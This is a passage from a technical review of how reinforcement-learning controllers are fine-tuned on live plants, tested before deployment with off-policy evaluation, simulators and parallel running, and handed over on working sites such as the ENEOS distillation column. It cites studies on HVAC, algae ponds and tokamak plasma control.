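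This protects the agent only against actions worse than the old controller's behaviour. An action worth −43 could still replace the good one. The floor also exists only for states in the log, so the tank agent would have no floor at 62.18 °C with the heater on.

### Unlearning and forgetting

Zhou and colleagues define *unlearning* as a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, from which the agent may recover. In *forgetting*, the agent loses what it gained from offline training, to the point where recovery becomes nearly impossible. An operator could not easily tell them apart in the first week, because both begin with the same drop.

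In one test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated robot on kitchen tasks and discarded the old data when fine-tuning began. The success rates of CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell to nearly 0% and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered, but struggled to improve on its pre-trained level. All three algorithms worked as intended when old data stayed in the training batches.

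The researchers then varied the old data's share of each batch between 0 and 25%. As the share fell, the critic's errors on the old rows grew, but its errors on the agent's new rows stayed small. An engineer who monitored only the error on recent data would therefore miss the problem. Setting aside a sample of log rows and regularly checking the critic against them could reveal it, although some of that error may be harmless if the plant no longer enters those states.

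Keeping the old data also had a drawback. Fine-tuning on mixed data with a pessimistic algorithm was slower than RLPD, the half-and-half method, which starts with untrained networks.

### A warm-up with the policy frozen

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), keeps the trained networks but not the data:

1. Train a policy and a critic offline, in most of their experiments with Cal-QL.
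2. Run that policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and store the transitions in an empty buffer.
3. Continue training both networks with soft actor-critic, using ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step. Use no pessimism and no old data.

The 5,000 warm-up transitions give the critic data on the states the new policy reaches and the rewards it earns there. They prevented the Q-values from collapsing. Without them, performance was worse or varied much more between runs. Replacing them with 5,000 transitions from the old dataset worked less well, and so did keeping the whole dataset. WSRL still lost some performance at first, but it recovered quickly and usually ended up performing better than methods that had kept the old data.

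Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. Offline training on about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality produced a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A method based on RLPD, given the same offline data, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This is only one task, but it shows that an imperfect offline policy can greatly reduce the live learning needed.

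Starting from the pre-trained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks. The pre-trained critic helped most where the offline data had broad coverage, and helped little on some other tasks. A relay's log has narrow coverage, so a critic trained on it may not help much.

### What this implies for a buffer of legacy data

Seeding the buffer with the old controller's log does not replace the warm-up, because the log covers only the states reached under the old controller. This matters more the further offline training has moved the policy from the old controller's behaviour. If IQL has simply copied the relay, the log and the warm-up data will be almost the same, but if the new policy keeps the tank at 65 °C, the log contains no data on the states it visits.

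An engineer can keep the log and also run the warm-up, but uniform sampling from a single buffer would then draw few warm-up rows. With a year's log of 105,120 rows, 5,000 warm-up rows would make up only 4.5% of the draws. Separate buffers would give them more weight. Discarding the log is riskier on a plant than in Zhou and colleagues' tasks, because a robot repeats the same short task while a plant's conditions change with the seasons.

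The warm-up also takes much longer on most plants. At the robot's pace, 5,000 steps took 11 minutes. They would take 14 hours at ten-second steps, 17 days at five-minute steps and 52 days at the 15-minute steps common in building simulations. The right number of warm-up steps for a plant is unknown, and the frozen policy has to run the equipment acceptably until the warm-up ends.

Even a brief drop in performance may be unacceptable. A simulated kitchen robot can be reset after it fails, but a boiler that loses steam pressure can stop a production line. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some unlearning may be unavoidable, for instance where a slight change in an action greatly changes the result. In an energy-saving project, the owner can easily convert the loss into a payback time. If learning raises costs by 30% for 20 days and the improved policy then saves 10%, the owner breaks even after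 another 60 days.

### A simulated building that did not recover within a year

For heating and cooling, the most direct test of fine-tuning is *Adaptive Policy Regularization for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning in HVAC Control*, by Liu, Balaji and colleagues. They trained agents offline on logs from a rule-based controller in a simulated five-zone building. They used TD3+BC, which trains an agent to choose actions with high estimated value while imitating the logged actions. When live learning began, they removed the imitation term from one agent, leaving ordinary TD3. A second agent used their own method, WISMAQ, which keeps that term. Each agent then learned for 35,000 steps of 15 minutes, about a year. The table gives average scores on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert agent scores 100.

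| Climate | Imitation removed, first five tests | Imitation removed, last five | WISMAQ, first five | WISMAQ, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 45 | 27 | 77 | 100 |
| Mixed | −4 | 5 | 69 | 100 |
| Cool | 76 | 73 | 82 | 99 |

The tests took place every 2,500 steps, so the first five span roughly four months. In the mixed climate, the agent without the imitation term performed no better than random control over that period and hardly better at the end of the year. Liu and colleagues report that this kind of fine-tuning made the offline policies worse, but they show the decline only as curves. They ran each setting three times, and some scores varied by more than 70 points between runs, so the ranking of the climates is unreliable.

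Summed over the tasks, the agents without the imitation term used 8% less energy than WISMAQ but had 2.4 times its comfort penalty. A building owner who monitored only electricity use would therefore have thought that fine-tuning was going well.

WISMAQ tracks a moving average of the critic's estimates and compares it with the average 500 steps earlier. If the newer average is high enough relative to the older one, an extra term in the policy's objective encourages exploration. Otherwise, the policy trains as it did offline. The method also puts the newest transition into every batch and uses ten pairs of critics. Its weakness is that rising estimates can reflect overestimation as well as progress. It still outperformed two established fine-tuning methods, which averaged 71 and 75 in the last five tests. When WISMAQ started with an empty buffer, it failed to learn a better policy, so it needed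 the old controller's data in this building.

### Eight days on an algae pond

The early loss was much shorter in a trial on real equipment reported in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning* (Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). The agent controlled the pH of an 80 m² open pond of microalgae near Almería, Spain. The algae consume carbon dioxide, which raises the pH, and the controller injects more to bring it back to 8. Sunlight, fresh water and air injections also disturb the pH.

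The team trained the agent offline on four days of data from a PID controller running without its derivative term. The agent then set the gas flow every ten seconds for eight days in June 2025. The system updated the agent's policy only at 23:59 each day, using a buffer that initially held the PID data and gradually filled with new rows. Each nightly session ran only 50 training rounds, compared with 4,000 offline, to avoid destabilising the policy.

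On the first morning, the pH overshot its target. After one nightly update, the overshoot was much smaller and the gas flow fluctuated less. The comparison is reasonably fair because both days fell on a weekend without harvesting and had similar conditions, but it covers only one pair of days. Gil and colleagues do not state the size of the overshoot. The largest deviation they report as caused by a disturbance during the trial is 0.11 pH units, on the fifth day, when fresh water flowed in for a long time. In the last three days, the largest was 0.08. The PID controller's largest deviation on its four days was 0.27, but the weather and inflows differed.

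Several features of the trial probably helped prevent a collapse. The update rules that Gil and colleagues give are those of DDPG, an ordinary off-policy algorithm. They contain no pessimism, so no deliberately lowered values entered the targets. Despite the paper's title, they contain no imitation term either. Overestimation was still possible, but the discount factor γ was only 0.9, so a constant error of one point per update could grow to at most 10 points, compared with 100 at γ = 0.99. Such a short horizon suits pH control, where gas injected now matters within minutes, but not a tank that stores heat for the evening.

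The reward formula also suited data from a competent controller. A PID log consists mostly of small errors, where a squared-error reward is almost flat, giving −0.01 for an error of 0.1 and −0.0001 for an error of 0.01. Gil and colleagues instead used −log(e² + ε), where e is the error and ε is a tiny constant, which gives about 4.6 and 9.2 for the same errors. The critic can therefore distinguish good control from very good control. Large errors count for relatively less, which was useful when technicians recalibrated the pH sensors on the third day.

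The team separated the effects of offline training and nightly learning in a simulation, using training data from April and test data from November. With a fixed policy, the agent had 3% less total error than the PID controller and changed the gas flow about half as much. With nightly updates, it had 8% less error and changed the gas flow 54% less. Offline training therefore produced most of the reduction in gas flow changes, while the nightly updates produced most of the improvement in accuracy. The journal version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), adds a comparison with model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant. The agent with nightly updates had 6% less error than model predictive control and changed the gas flow 11% less.

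Freezing the policy between training sessions lets engineers at any plant examine each new version before it runs and restore the previous one if performance drops. However, a mistake can continue until the next training session. A fixed policy without added noise also produces data as narrow as a relay's, so variety comes only from the changes between versions.

### Adding a correction to the old controller's output

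Another way to limit early losses is to leave the legacy controller running and let the agent add a correction to its command. If the corrections start near zero, the agent changes little at first, and limiting their size restricts the damage it can do later. In the one-variable plant x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, the legacy rule u = −0.4x gives x′ = 0.7x. If the agent can add at most 0.5 to the command in either direction, the worst it can do is push the same way at every step. Without other disturbances, x then settles 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83 from the setpoint, whereas an agent in full control could make the plant unstable.

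Daoudi, Mavkov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on three real throttle valves, which regulate the air supply to car engines. They kept a PI controller fixed and trained a TD3 agent, whose output range they halved, to correct it. They did not seed the agent with logs, so its prior knowledge came from the PI controller. On two valves, the combination reached good performance clearly sooner than an agent without the PI controller. On the third, which was the easiest to control, the difference was slight. Both agents eventually tracked the target better than the PI controller alone, though they sometimes settled slightly off target.

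The restriction also limited what the agent could achieve. With strong noise in the commands or the measurements, the corrected controller sometimes did worse than the unrestricted agent. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that the PI controller performed so poorly in those cases that a good command lay outside the agent's range. Training took 2,500 five-second attempts, or about three hours. At 20 decisions a second, that is 250,000 steps, which would take nearly two and a half years on a plant with five-minute steps.

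The benefit of a legacy controller can also depend on the operating range. In a pH-control test from *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023), an agent without a prior PI controller responded more slowly at high setpoints, where the acid has little effect on the pH. Bloor and colleagues describe a related design that builds the PID structure into the policy network.

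A learned correction can still be unsafe. In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) added a learned correction to a PID controller in the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. They trained the agent on a 65% loss of one feed and also tested it on a 70% loss. At 70%, the learned controller alone could not stabilise the flow. In the combined system, the PID controller, which had become inactive during the smaller disturbance, became active again and supplied the remaining control action.

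Results were worse when the agent received all 41 plant measurements instead of one. When the agent corrected the PID controller's commands all the time, the average reward was −21,845, compared with −14,942 for the PID controller alone. Pre-training the agent to imitate the PID controller hardly changed this. When the agent made corrections only in conditions that a statistical model identified as abnormal, the average reward was −14,342. An agent that replaced the PID controller in those conditions did almost as well, at −14,364. In this test, restricting when the agent acted mattered far more than whether it added to the PID controller's command or replaced it. Abbas and colleagues used the same random seed for every version, so the small differences mean little.

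### Noise, wear and rate limits

An agent that learns live usually needs to vary its actions, and random noise can wear out equipment. Soft actor-critic draws a new random action at every step. For a single valve, its usual entropy setting corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 4.5% of the valve's range, so two successive draws differ by about 5% of the range on average, even if the plant is steady. Over a day, the valve travels the equivalent of more than 14 full strokes at five-minute steps, or more than 430 at ten-second steps.

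Holding each random offset for an hour would reduce the five-minute figure to little more than one stroke a day. It would also reveal more about a slow plant, because offsets that change at every step partly cancel out before the plant responds. In the one-variable plant under the old rule, noise with a standard deviation of 1, redrawn at each step, moves x by about 0.7, while a constant offset of 1 moves it by about 1.7. This larger effect also makes held offsets riskier, so an engineer should set their size by the deviation the plant can tolerate, not by valve movement.

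A rate limit, which caps how far a command may change in one step, protects the equipment from sudden jumps. If the limit is 2% and the agent asks for a 10% increase, the valve moves by only 2%. The state therefore needs to include the previous command, because it determines which commands are possible next. A rate limit alone does not prevent wear, since a valve that moves 2% every ten seconds, alternating direction, travels the equivalent of about 170 full strokes a day. Including a penalty for command changes in the reward addresses wear more directly.

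None of these studies established a safe level of exploration noise for industrial equipment in general. The closest precedent on a working plant is Luo and colleagues' chiller agent, which explored rarely and only among permitted actions.

### Learned recovery policies

A second policy trained to avoid failures, called a recovery policy, can also supervise the agent's exploration. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines a recovery policy with a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. If the predicted risk of the agent's next action is too high, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed during live learning, because failures are too rare to retrain them reliably.

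This cut failures during learning by 73% on a real robot arm that had to push objects without hitting obstacles and kick a ball without losing it. In simulation, it cut failures by 44% on average, but about 880 to 3,400 failed attempts per task remained over a million steps. That may be acceptable where failures do little damage, but a plant owner would want to know how many failures remain, not just the percentage reduction.

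The training data are a further obstacle. For each real task, Li and colleagues recorded 40 to 80 examples each of success, recovery from near-failure, and failure. A person deliberately guided the robot into the failures. A legacy log usually has plenty of successes but hardly any recoveries or failures. When the researchers replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched the learned model for safe actions, failures increased in every simulated task and more than doubled in the one with a rolling ball. An engineer with only a model fitted to normal operation would therefore have little to build a recovery policy from.

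The prediction must also extend far enough ahead to detect states that are still within the limits but from which no action can prevent a violation, as can happen in the tank with the heavy heating element.

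## How can a learned controller be tested before it controls anything?

Engineers can test a learned policy before it reaches the equipment by estimating its performance from the log, requiring a statistical guarantee, trying it on a simulator, or running it alongside the old controller without letting it act. Most of these tests rely on the same log that trained the policy, so they usually don't cover actions missing from that log.

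### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a policy would perform from data that another policy gathered. The classic method, importance sampling, divides the log into trajectories, such as single days, and gives each one a weight:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

In each ratio, β is the probability that the legacy controller takes the logged action in that state, and π is the probability that the new policy would take it. The plant's randomness cancels because it is the same for both. The estimate is the average, over all days, of each day's total reward times its weight, so a day that the new policy would produce twice as often as the legacy controller counts double.

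For an action that the legacy controller never takes, β is zero and the ratio is undefined. The software gives no warning, because such an action never appears in the log. The tank's relay always gives the same command in the same state, so any day on which a deterministic new policy would have acted differently, even once, gets a weight of zero. If this happens every day, the estimate is zero. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) scales total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so missing actions make a policy look worse than it is. The tank's rewards are all negative, so zero is the best possible score, and any policy that differed from the relay every day would look perfect.

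A little randomness in the log makes the calculation valid, but the result is rarely useful. Suppose the old controller picked the less usual of two commands 2% of the time, at random, and the new policy would always pick it in three particular situations each day. Each of those three rows has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the weights multiply to 125,000. The old controller would make all three choices on one day in 125,000, or about once every 342 years. At five-minute steps, the other 285 commands that day would also have to be the usual ones, which happens on 0.3% of days. An estimate from a few years of data would almost certainly be zero, and if the data did include a matching day, that day alone would determine the result.

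Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Here it would return the reward of the one matching day. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that the data needed for safe improvement by importance sampling grow exponentially with the number of steps.

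Engineers can get smaller weights by evaluating a policy closer to the old one. If the plant followed the new policy 10% of the time and the old controller otherwise, the rare command would have a probability of 0.118 and a weight of 5.9, and the weights for three such commands would multiply to 205. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this no longer evaluates the new policy itself.

Website operators have the same problem when a fixed rule decides what visitors see. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) solves it by using the randomness of users' clicks, for which a plant has no obvious equivalent. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the rule's threshold, an approach that also applies to a relay. While the tank is warming, the relay keeps heating at 61.99 °C and switches off at 62.01 °C.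 The two situations are nearly identical, so comparing what follows shows the effect of a minute's heating near 62 °C, but not at 65 °C.

### Ranges instead of estimates

An engineer can also calculate a range for the policy's value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) do this in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* by assuming that the average result changes only gradually with the situation or the action. Suppose a chiller has always run with a water setpoint of 7 °C and used 100 kW on average. If an engineer is confident that each degree changes the average power by at most 8 kW, the chiller would use between 84 and 116 kW at 9 °C. That range includes 100 kW, so the engineer can't tell from the log alone whether the change would save energy. As with the vent on the pressure vessel, more data at the same setpoint would not narrow the range. The 8 kW limit has to come from physics or a test.

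*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) calculates similar ranges for long sequences of decisions. In one comparison, its lower bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85 on a relative scale as the sample grew, while a bound based on importance sampling stayed near zero. According to the paper, the importance sampling bound can require ten million trajectories to become tight.

### Fitted Q evaluation and learned models

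Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights by learning a Q-function for the policy under test:

1. Start with any Q-function.
2. For each logged row, calculate the target y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take next.
3. Fit a new Q-function to these targets, and repeat from step 2 until the values settle.
4. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the states in which the policy would typically start.

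The targets contain no maximum, so the method doesn't systematically select overestimates as Q-learning does. But the policy under test may already choose actions that its own critic overrated. If the evaluation uses the same log and a similar network, it will probably overrate the same actions and so agree with the critic. Step 2 also needs a value for π(s′) even if no row contains that action, so the unfilled cells in the tank's table would distort this evaluation as they distorted Q-learning.

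In model-based evaluation, the engineer fits a model of the plant to the log, runs the new policy in that model and adds up the rewards. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) draws many new datasets at random from the logged trajectories, fits a model to each, and uses the spread of the predicted values to estimate a lower confidence bound on the policy's true value.

That spread measures uncertainty from limited data, not uncertainty about actions missing from the data. In the one-variable plant, every resampled dataset follows the same old rule, so common fitting software would return nearly the same false model each time, with a = 0.60 and b = −0.24. If someone proposes the rule u = 0.4x, which adds heat when the plant is already too warm, all the fitted models predict that a deviation will shrink by about half at each step, with a narrow confidence interval. On the real plant, it would grow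 by 10% at each step.

### Guarantees, and what they assume

Some methods go further and promise that a new policy will meet a minimum standard. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, the user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable error rate δ, and the guarantee has the form

P( the algorithm returns a policy that performs below ρ₋ ) ≤ δ

The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate policy. It then applies a method from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) to the rest to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

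Separate test data matter because each additional candidate tested on the same data adds another chance of error. Repeated updates also increase the chance of error. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the error limit for k successive improvements from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the limit for one improvement. With δ at 5% and a new policy every week, the limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks.

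The strictest version of the lower bound subtracts several terms from the average weighted reward, including 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)), where n is the number of trajectories, c is a cap on any single weighted reward and δ is the allowed error rate. If δ is 5% and c is 50, which lets one rare command count in full, a year of daily trajectories gives a deduction of 1.18 on a scale where a perfect policy scores 1. Reducing this deduction to 0.05 would take about 24 years of data. A lower cap would need less data but also removes some of the reward that the policy earned. Two looser versions of the bound also need less data, but their error rate can exceed δ.

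A plant log breaks several of the conditions behind this guarantee:

- The method needs the probability of each logged action. A relay's probabilities are all 0 or 1, and nobody knows an operator's.
- Trajectories must be independent, but a plant starts each day in the condition in which the previous day left it.
- The plant must not change. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if it does, and heat exchangers foul and seasons turn.

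The actions missing from the logs at least cause a harmless failure. A policy that differs from the relay every day scores zero on a 0-to-1 scale, and the algorithm returns no solution. But "performance" means average reward, so even a valid guarantee would not limit how often the tank overheats.

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), uses row counts instead of weights. If a combination of state and action appears fewer than N times in the log, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the old controller did. Among the remaining actions it picks the one with the highest estimated value. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

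performance of new policy ≥ performance of old controller − ζ

where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − predicted improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward.

SPIBB returns the relay's own policy when it is trained on the relay's log, which is safe but no improvement. The untried command has a count of zero in the log, so SPIBB leaves its probability at the relay's value, zero.

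Even with more varied data, the guarantee requires far more rows than a plant has. Suppose the tank has 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.99, V = 50 and δ = 5%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) found N = 10 to be the best compromise in its experiments. For the tank, ζ is then about 41,000 before subtracting the predicted improvement, so the guarantee allows a loss hundreds of times larger than any possible reward. Reducing this figure to 5 points would take about 680 million rows, or 1,300 years of one-minute data, for each combination that the policy may change.

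The rule works much better than its guarantee suggests. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small simulated problems 100,000 times, and SPIBB beat the competing methods on average and in its worst runs. An engineer could use the rule without the guarantee, letting the policy depart from the old controller only where the log has enough examples. The theory also assumes a finite list of states and a known old controller. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers cases where engineers must estimate the old policy from its data, as with human operators.

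### A simulator that reproduces the past

Simulators are the most common place to test a policy, and engineers usually judge them by how well they reproduce the log. This is a weak test. On the tank, a model that always predicts no temperature change has an average error of only 0.07 °C a minute, even though the heater has no effect in that model.

Goldfeder and Sipple (2023), in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, describe an early version of the office simulator in which seeding raised the bill. They adjusted eight physical parameters to fit six hours of recorded room temperatures, always replaying the building's own control policy. At the end of the six hours, the average error was 0.64 °C, down from 2.1 °C before calibration. It was 0.63 °C for the same hours of the next day, but 1.18 °C that afternoon.

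The fitted parameters suggest a larger problem. Six of the eight ended at a limit of their range, including the coefficient for heat loss to the outside air, which the search set to its maximum of 800. Goldfeder and Sipple think this made up for sunlight and other radiation, which the simulator left out. They consider the wall properties plausible, but the fitted interior walls had less than half the density of air and conducted heat almost twice as well as copper. Errors in parameter values that cancel out under the old policy may not cancel out under a new one, and the replay could not reveal this because it never tried a different setpoint.

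Bloor and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about its structure. Varying the wall density tests the effect of uncertain parameters, but it can't correct a structural error such as leaving sunlight out of the model.

An agent can also exploit such errors. In *SMPL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built five simulators of industrial processes, including beer fermentation and penicillin production, and observed that learning agents tended to exploit them. Many of the simulators' equations are approximations that hold only within a certain range, so the paper recommends keeping states and actions within a relatively small range.

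### Tests that a wrong model fails

A better test checks what happens when the command changes. In a held-out step test, operators change a setpoint by a known amount and the engineer keeps those rows out of the fitting data. The model then has to predict the direction, size and timing of the response. Raising the setpoint of the one-variable plant by 5, as before, is such a test. At x = 10, the three models that fit the old log perfectly now disagree:

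| Model | Error on the old log | Predicted next x after the step |
|---|---|---|
| True plant | 0 | 8 |
| Heating has no effect | 0 | 7 |
| Heating cools | 0 | 6 |

One step is enough here because there is no noise. On a real plant, the engineer would repeat the step in both directions and at different loads. Old logs sometimes contain usable steps. Either way, the result is valid only for the range tested.

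Engineers can check, without new data, whether a model's outputs change in the physically correct direction, which is a simpler form of the sensitivity tests in the chiller trials. In the model, more heating should warm the water, and opening a cooling valve wider should not raise the outlet temperature. Engineers can also check the energy balance, since a simulated room should not gain more heat than its heaters, occupants and surroundings supply. These checks rule out bad models with little effort, but a model can get every direction right and still get the best setpoint wrong.

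Testing the policy in a second simulator with a different structure also helps. If the policy does well only in the simulator it was trained in, it has probably learned that simulator's errors. Good results in both are weaker evidence that the policy works, because both simulators may be built from the same log.

### RL4F, a benchmark for fusion plasma

Nuclear fusion research is an unusually well-documented case of testing policies on simulators fitted to logs. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Each experiment, called a shot, lasts a few seconds, and machine time is scarce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) describes RL4F, a benchmark built from the records of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A policy controls the power and torque of the particle beams, the gas supply and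 the microwave heating. It must make a profile follow a target that changes in steps. A profile is the values of some quantity from the plasma's core to its edge.

The benchmark works as follows:

1. Train 25 recurrent networks on about 18,000 past shots, sampled every 20 milliseconds. Together they form the reference model.
2. Start the reference model from recorded states and replay the recorded commands, but let the model generate the plasma's response. After filtering, this gives 5,882 artificial shots with 945,828 steps.
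3. Let each algorithm learn from 5,282 of these shots, and tune its settings on another 300.
4. Let the finished policy control the reference model in the last 300 shots, ten times each, and measure its average distance from the target profile.

The June 2026 paper covers four tasks. The table gives the average error on each task for eight of its twelve methods, in that task's own units.

| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
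|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.76 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 8,775 |
| TD3+BC | 13.13 | 0.836 | 0.301 | 7,629 |
| CQL | 13.58 | 0.865 | 0.362 | 6,162 |
| IQL | 16.23 | 0.831 | 0.302 | 7,526 |
| PPO | 9.36 | 0.733 | 0.240 | 6,333 |
| MOPO | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| COMBO | 8.09 | 0.691 | 0.264 | 6,096 |
| RAMBO | 8.03 | 1.583 | 0.655 | 5,358 |

The last four methods practise in a model that they fit to the artificial data. PPO is an ordinary algorithm that learns from its own practice runs, COMBO adds CQL's penalty, and RAMBO trains against a deliberately unfavourable model. On every task, the best result came from one of these four, but no method was best on all of them. RAMBO had the lowest error on rotation but the highest error of all twelve methods on density and temperature.

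A later version, which the NeurIPS 2026 conference accepted, has six tasks. According to Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), model-based methods again did best on all six, with errors about 20 to 55% lower than imitation's, while some offline methods did worse than imitation. On rotation, two other model-based methods, MOBILE and BAMCTS, had errors of 26.86 and 24.38.

How far these results apply to the real tokamak depends on how accurately the reference model predicts it. On real shots held out from training, the reference model explained between 29 and 89% of the variation, depending on the quantity, and 45% for the main component of rotation. The models that the algorithms fitted to the artificial data matched the reference model much more closely, explaining 91% of that component's variation in artificial shots. They also used the same network design as the reference model, which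 may have given model-based methods an advantage. The standard errors are small, but they cover only differences between simulated runs, not the reference model's own error. Bao and colleagues say that a good score doesn't replace tests on the device.

### From the simulator to the tokamak

An engineer who chooses an algorithm because it ranked well in one test may find it among the worst in another, as related experiments on DIII-D show. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on three simulated shots. PPO had the lowest error, at 29.5. MOPO, which came third on rotation in RL4F, was second to last at 84.6, while MOBILE, the worst on rotation in RL4F, came third. The reason for these differences is unclear, because the methods learned from real records in this study and from artificial ones in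 RL4F, and the number of test shots also differed.

*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on two simulators of different designs, both fitted to logs. The table gives the total reward for rotation; values closer to zero are better.

| What the policy receives | Recurrent simulator | Transformer simulator |
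|---|---|---|
| Current readings | −383 | −372 |
| Last ten steps | −375 | −469 |
| Current readings and its own memory | −362 | −441 |
| Current readings and the time | −316 | −418 |
| Current readings and the plasma model's memory | −299 | −345 |

Adding time to the policy's inputs clearly helped on one simulator and hurt on the other. The policy in the last row performed best on both, which is stronger evidence than a result from a single simulator.

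The same study tested the effect of live signals. The simulators use smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after each shot, but the controller receives noisier estimates in real time. When the researchers imitated these estimates in the recurrent simulator, the best policy's score on rotation fell from −299 to −1,032. Training with the imitated signals raised it to −405. Any plant whose historian smooths or corrects its data could run the same check before handover by feeding the policy the raw signals.

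On the real tokamak, the PPO policy from the rotation study moved the profile in the right direction when the target changed, but left a steady offset that had not appeared in simulation. The researchers attribute this mainly to noisier signals. Their model also had no actuator delays, and the machine had changed over the decade covered by the records. In two shots, the newer policy's typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for electron temperature, which stayed too high. Two shots are too few to judge the method, but they show that good tracking in simulation did not fully carry over to the real machine.

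### Running in parallel without authority

Before a handover, engineers can connect the agent to the live plant without letting it act. The legacy controller keeps running the plant while the agent receives the same measurements and the historian records the commands the agent would have given. This costs little and adds almost no risk.

Parallel running is a good test of the installation. It shows whether readings arrive on time and in the right units, how the agent responds to a failed sensor, and how often it proposes commands outside the permitted range. If the agent includes a plant model, engineers can compare its predictions with what happens next, though only for the old controller's commands. The agent's state has to contain the command the plant actually received. If it contains the agent's own last command instead, or adds up an error the agent cannot correct, it will diverge from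 actual plant conditions during the trial.

How often the agent agrees with the old controller can be a very misleading measure. Suppose a new policy for the tank switches the heater off at 65 °C instead of 62 °C and otherwise follows the relay's rule. During the parallel run, the two disagree when the water passes 62 °C. The relay then switches the heater off and the water starts to cool. The new policy leaves a heater off until 58 °C, so it agrees with the relay again. They disagree once per cycle, or about 13 minutes a day, so the agreement rate is 99.1%. But if the new policy had control, the water would spend about 43% of the time above 62 °C. If the tank also had a fault that appeared only at 64 °C, months of parallel running would not reveal it.

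Low agreement can be equally uninformative. A policy that keeps the water between 59.5 and 60.5 °C would often choose a different action from the relay's for the next minute, although the temperature would never leave the relay's range.

Engineers can learn more by examining the disagreements than by counting them. They can sort them by situation and ask operators what each proposed command would do. Some proposals will turn out to be mistakes, perhaps because the agent lacks information that the operators have. Others may be improvements, but the parallel run can't confirm this because the plant responds only to the old controller's commands. Someone has to carry them out to find out, either in a planned step test or by approving them in normal operation, as operators did at the Japanese energy company ENEOS.

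## How has control been handed over on working plants, and how reliable has it been?

ENEOS Materials, the ENEOS group's synthetic-rubber company, has the longest published record of a learned controller running chemical equipment. At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators approved the controller's proposals one by one for six months before it took control of part of a distillation column. It has now run that part for more than four years. Even a record this long provides limited evidence about rare failures.

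### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report sponsored by Yokogawa, the control-system manufacturer that supplied the agent. Before the project, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible without harming product quality. ENEOS chose this problem because conventional controllers had not fully solved it, and did not change the loops that already worked well.

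The legacy controller was thus a person making about 96 rounds of adjustments a day. The agent did not start from a replay buffer seeded with those adjustments. It learned in a simulator, so the plant's records influenced it only through the simulator's model. The handover had four stages:

1. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the agent in it.
2. Engineers checked the agent's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it again.
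3. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system.
4. The agent set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the agent and return to conventional operation.

Unlike parallel running, the third stage shows how the plant responds to the agent's own proposals, but only to those that operators accept. If operators refuse one proposal in fifty, nobody finds out what the refused actions would have done, and the agent may take similar actions when no one is there to refuse them. The refusals therefore deserve close study before the fourth stage. Control Global does not report how many proposals operators refused at Yokkaichi.

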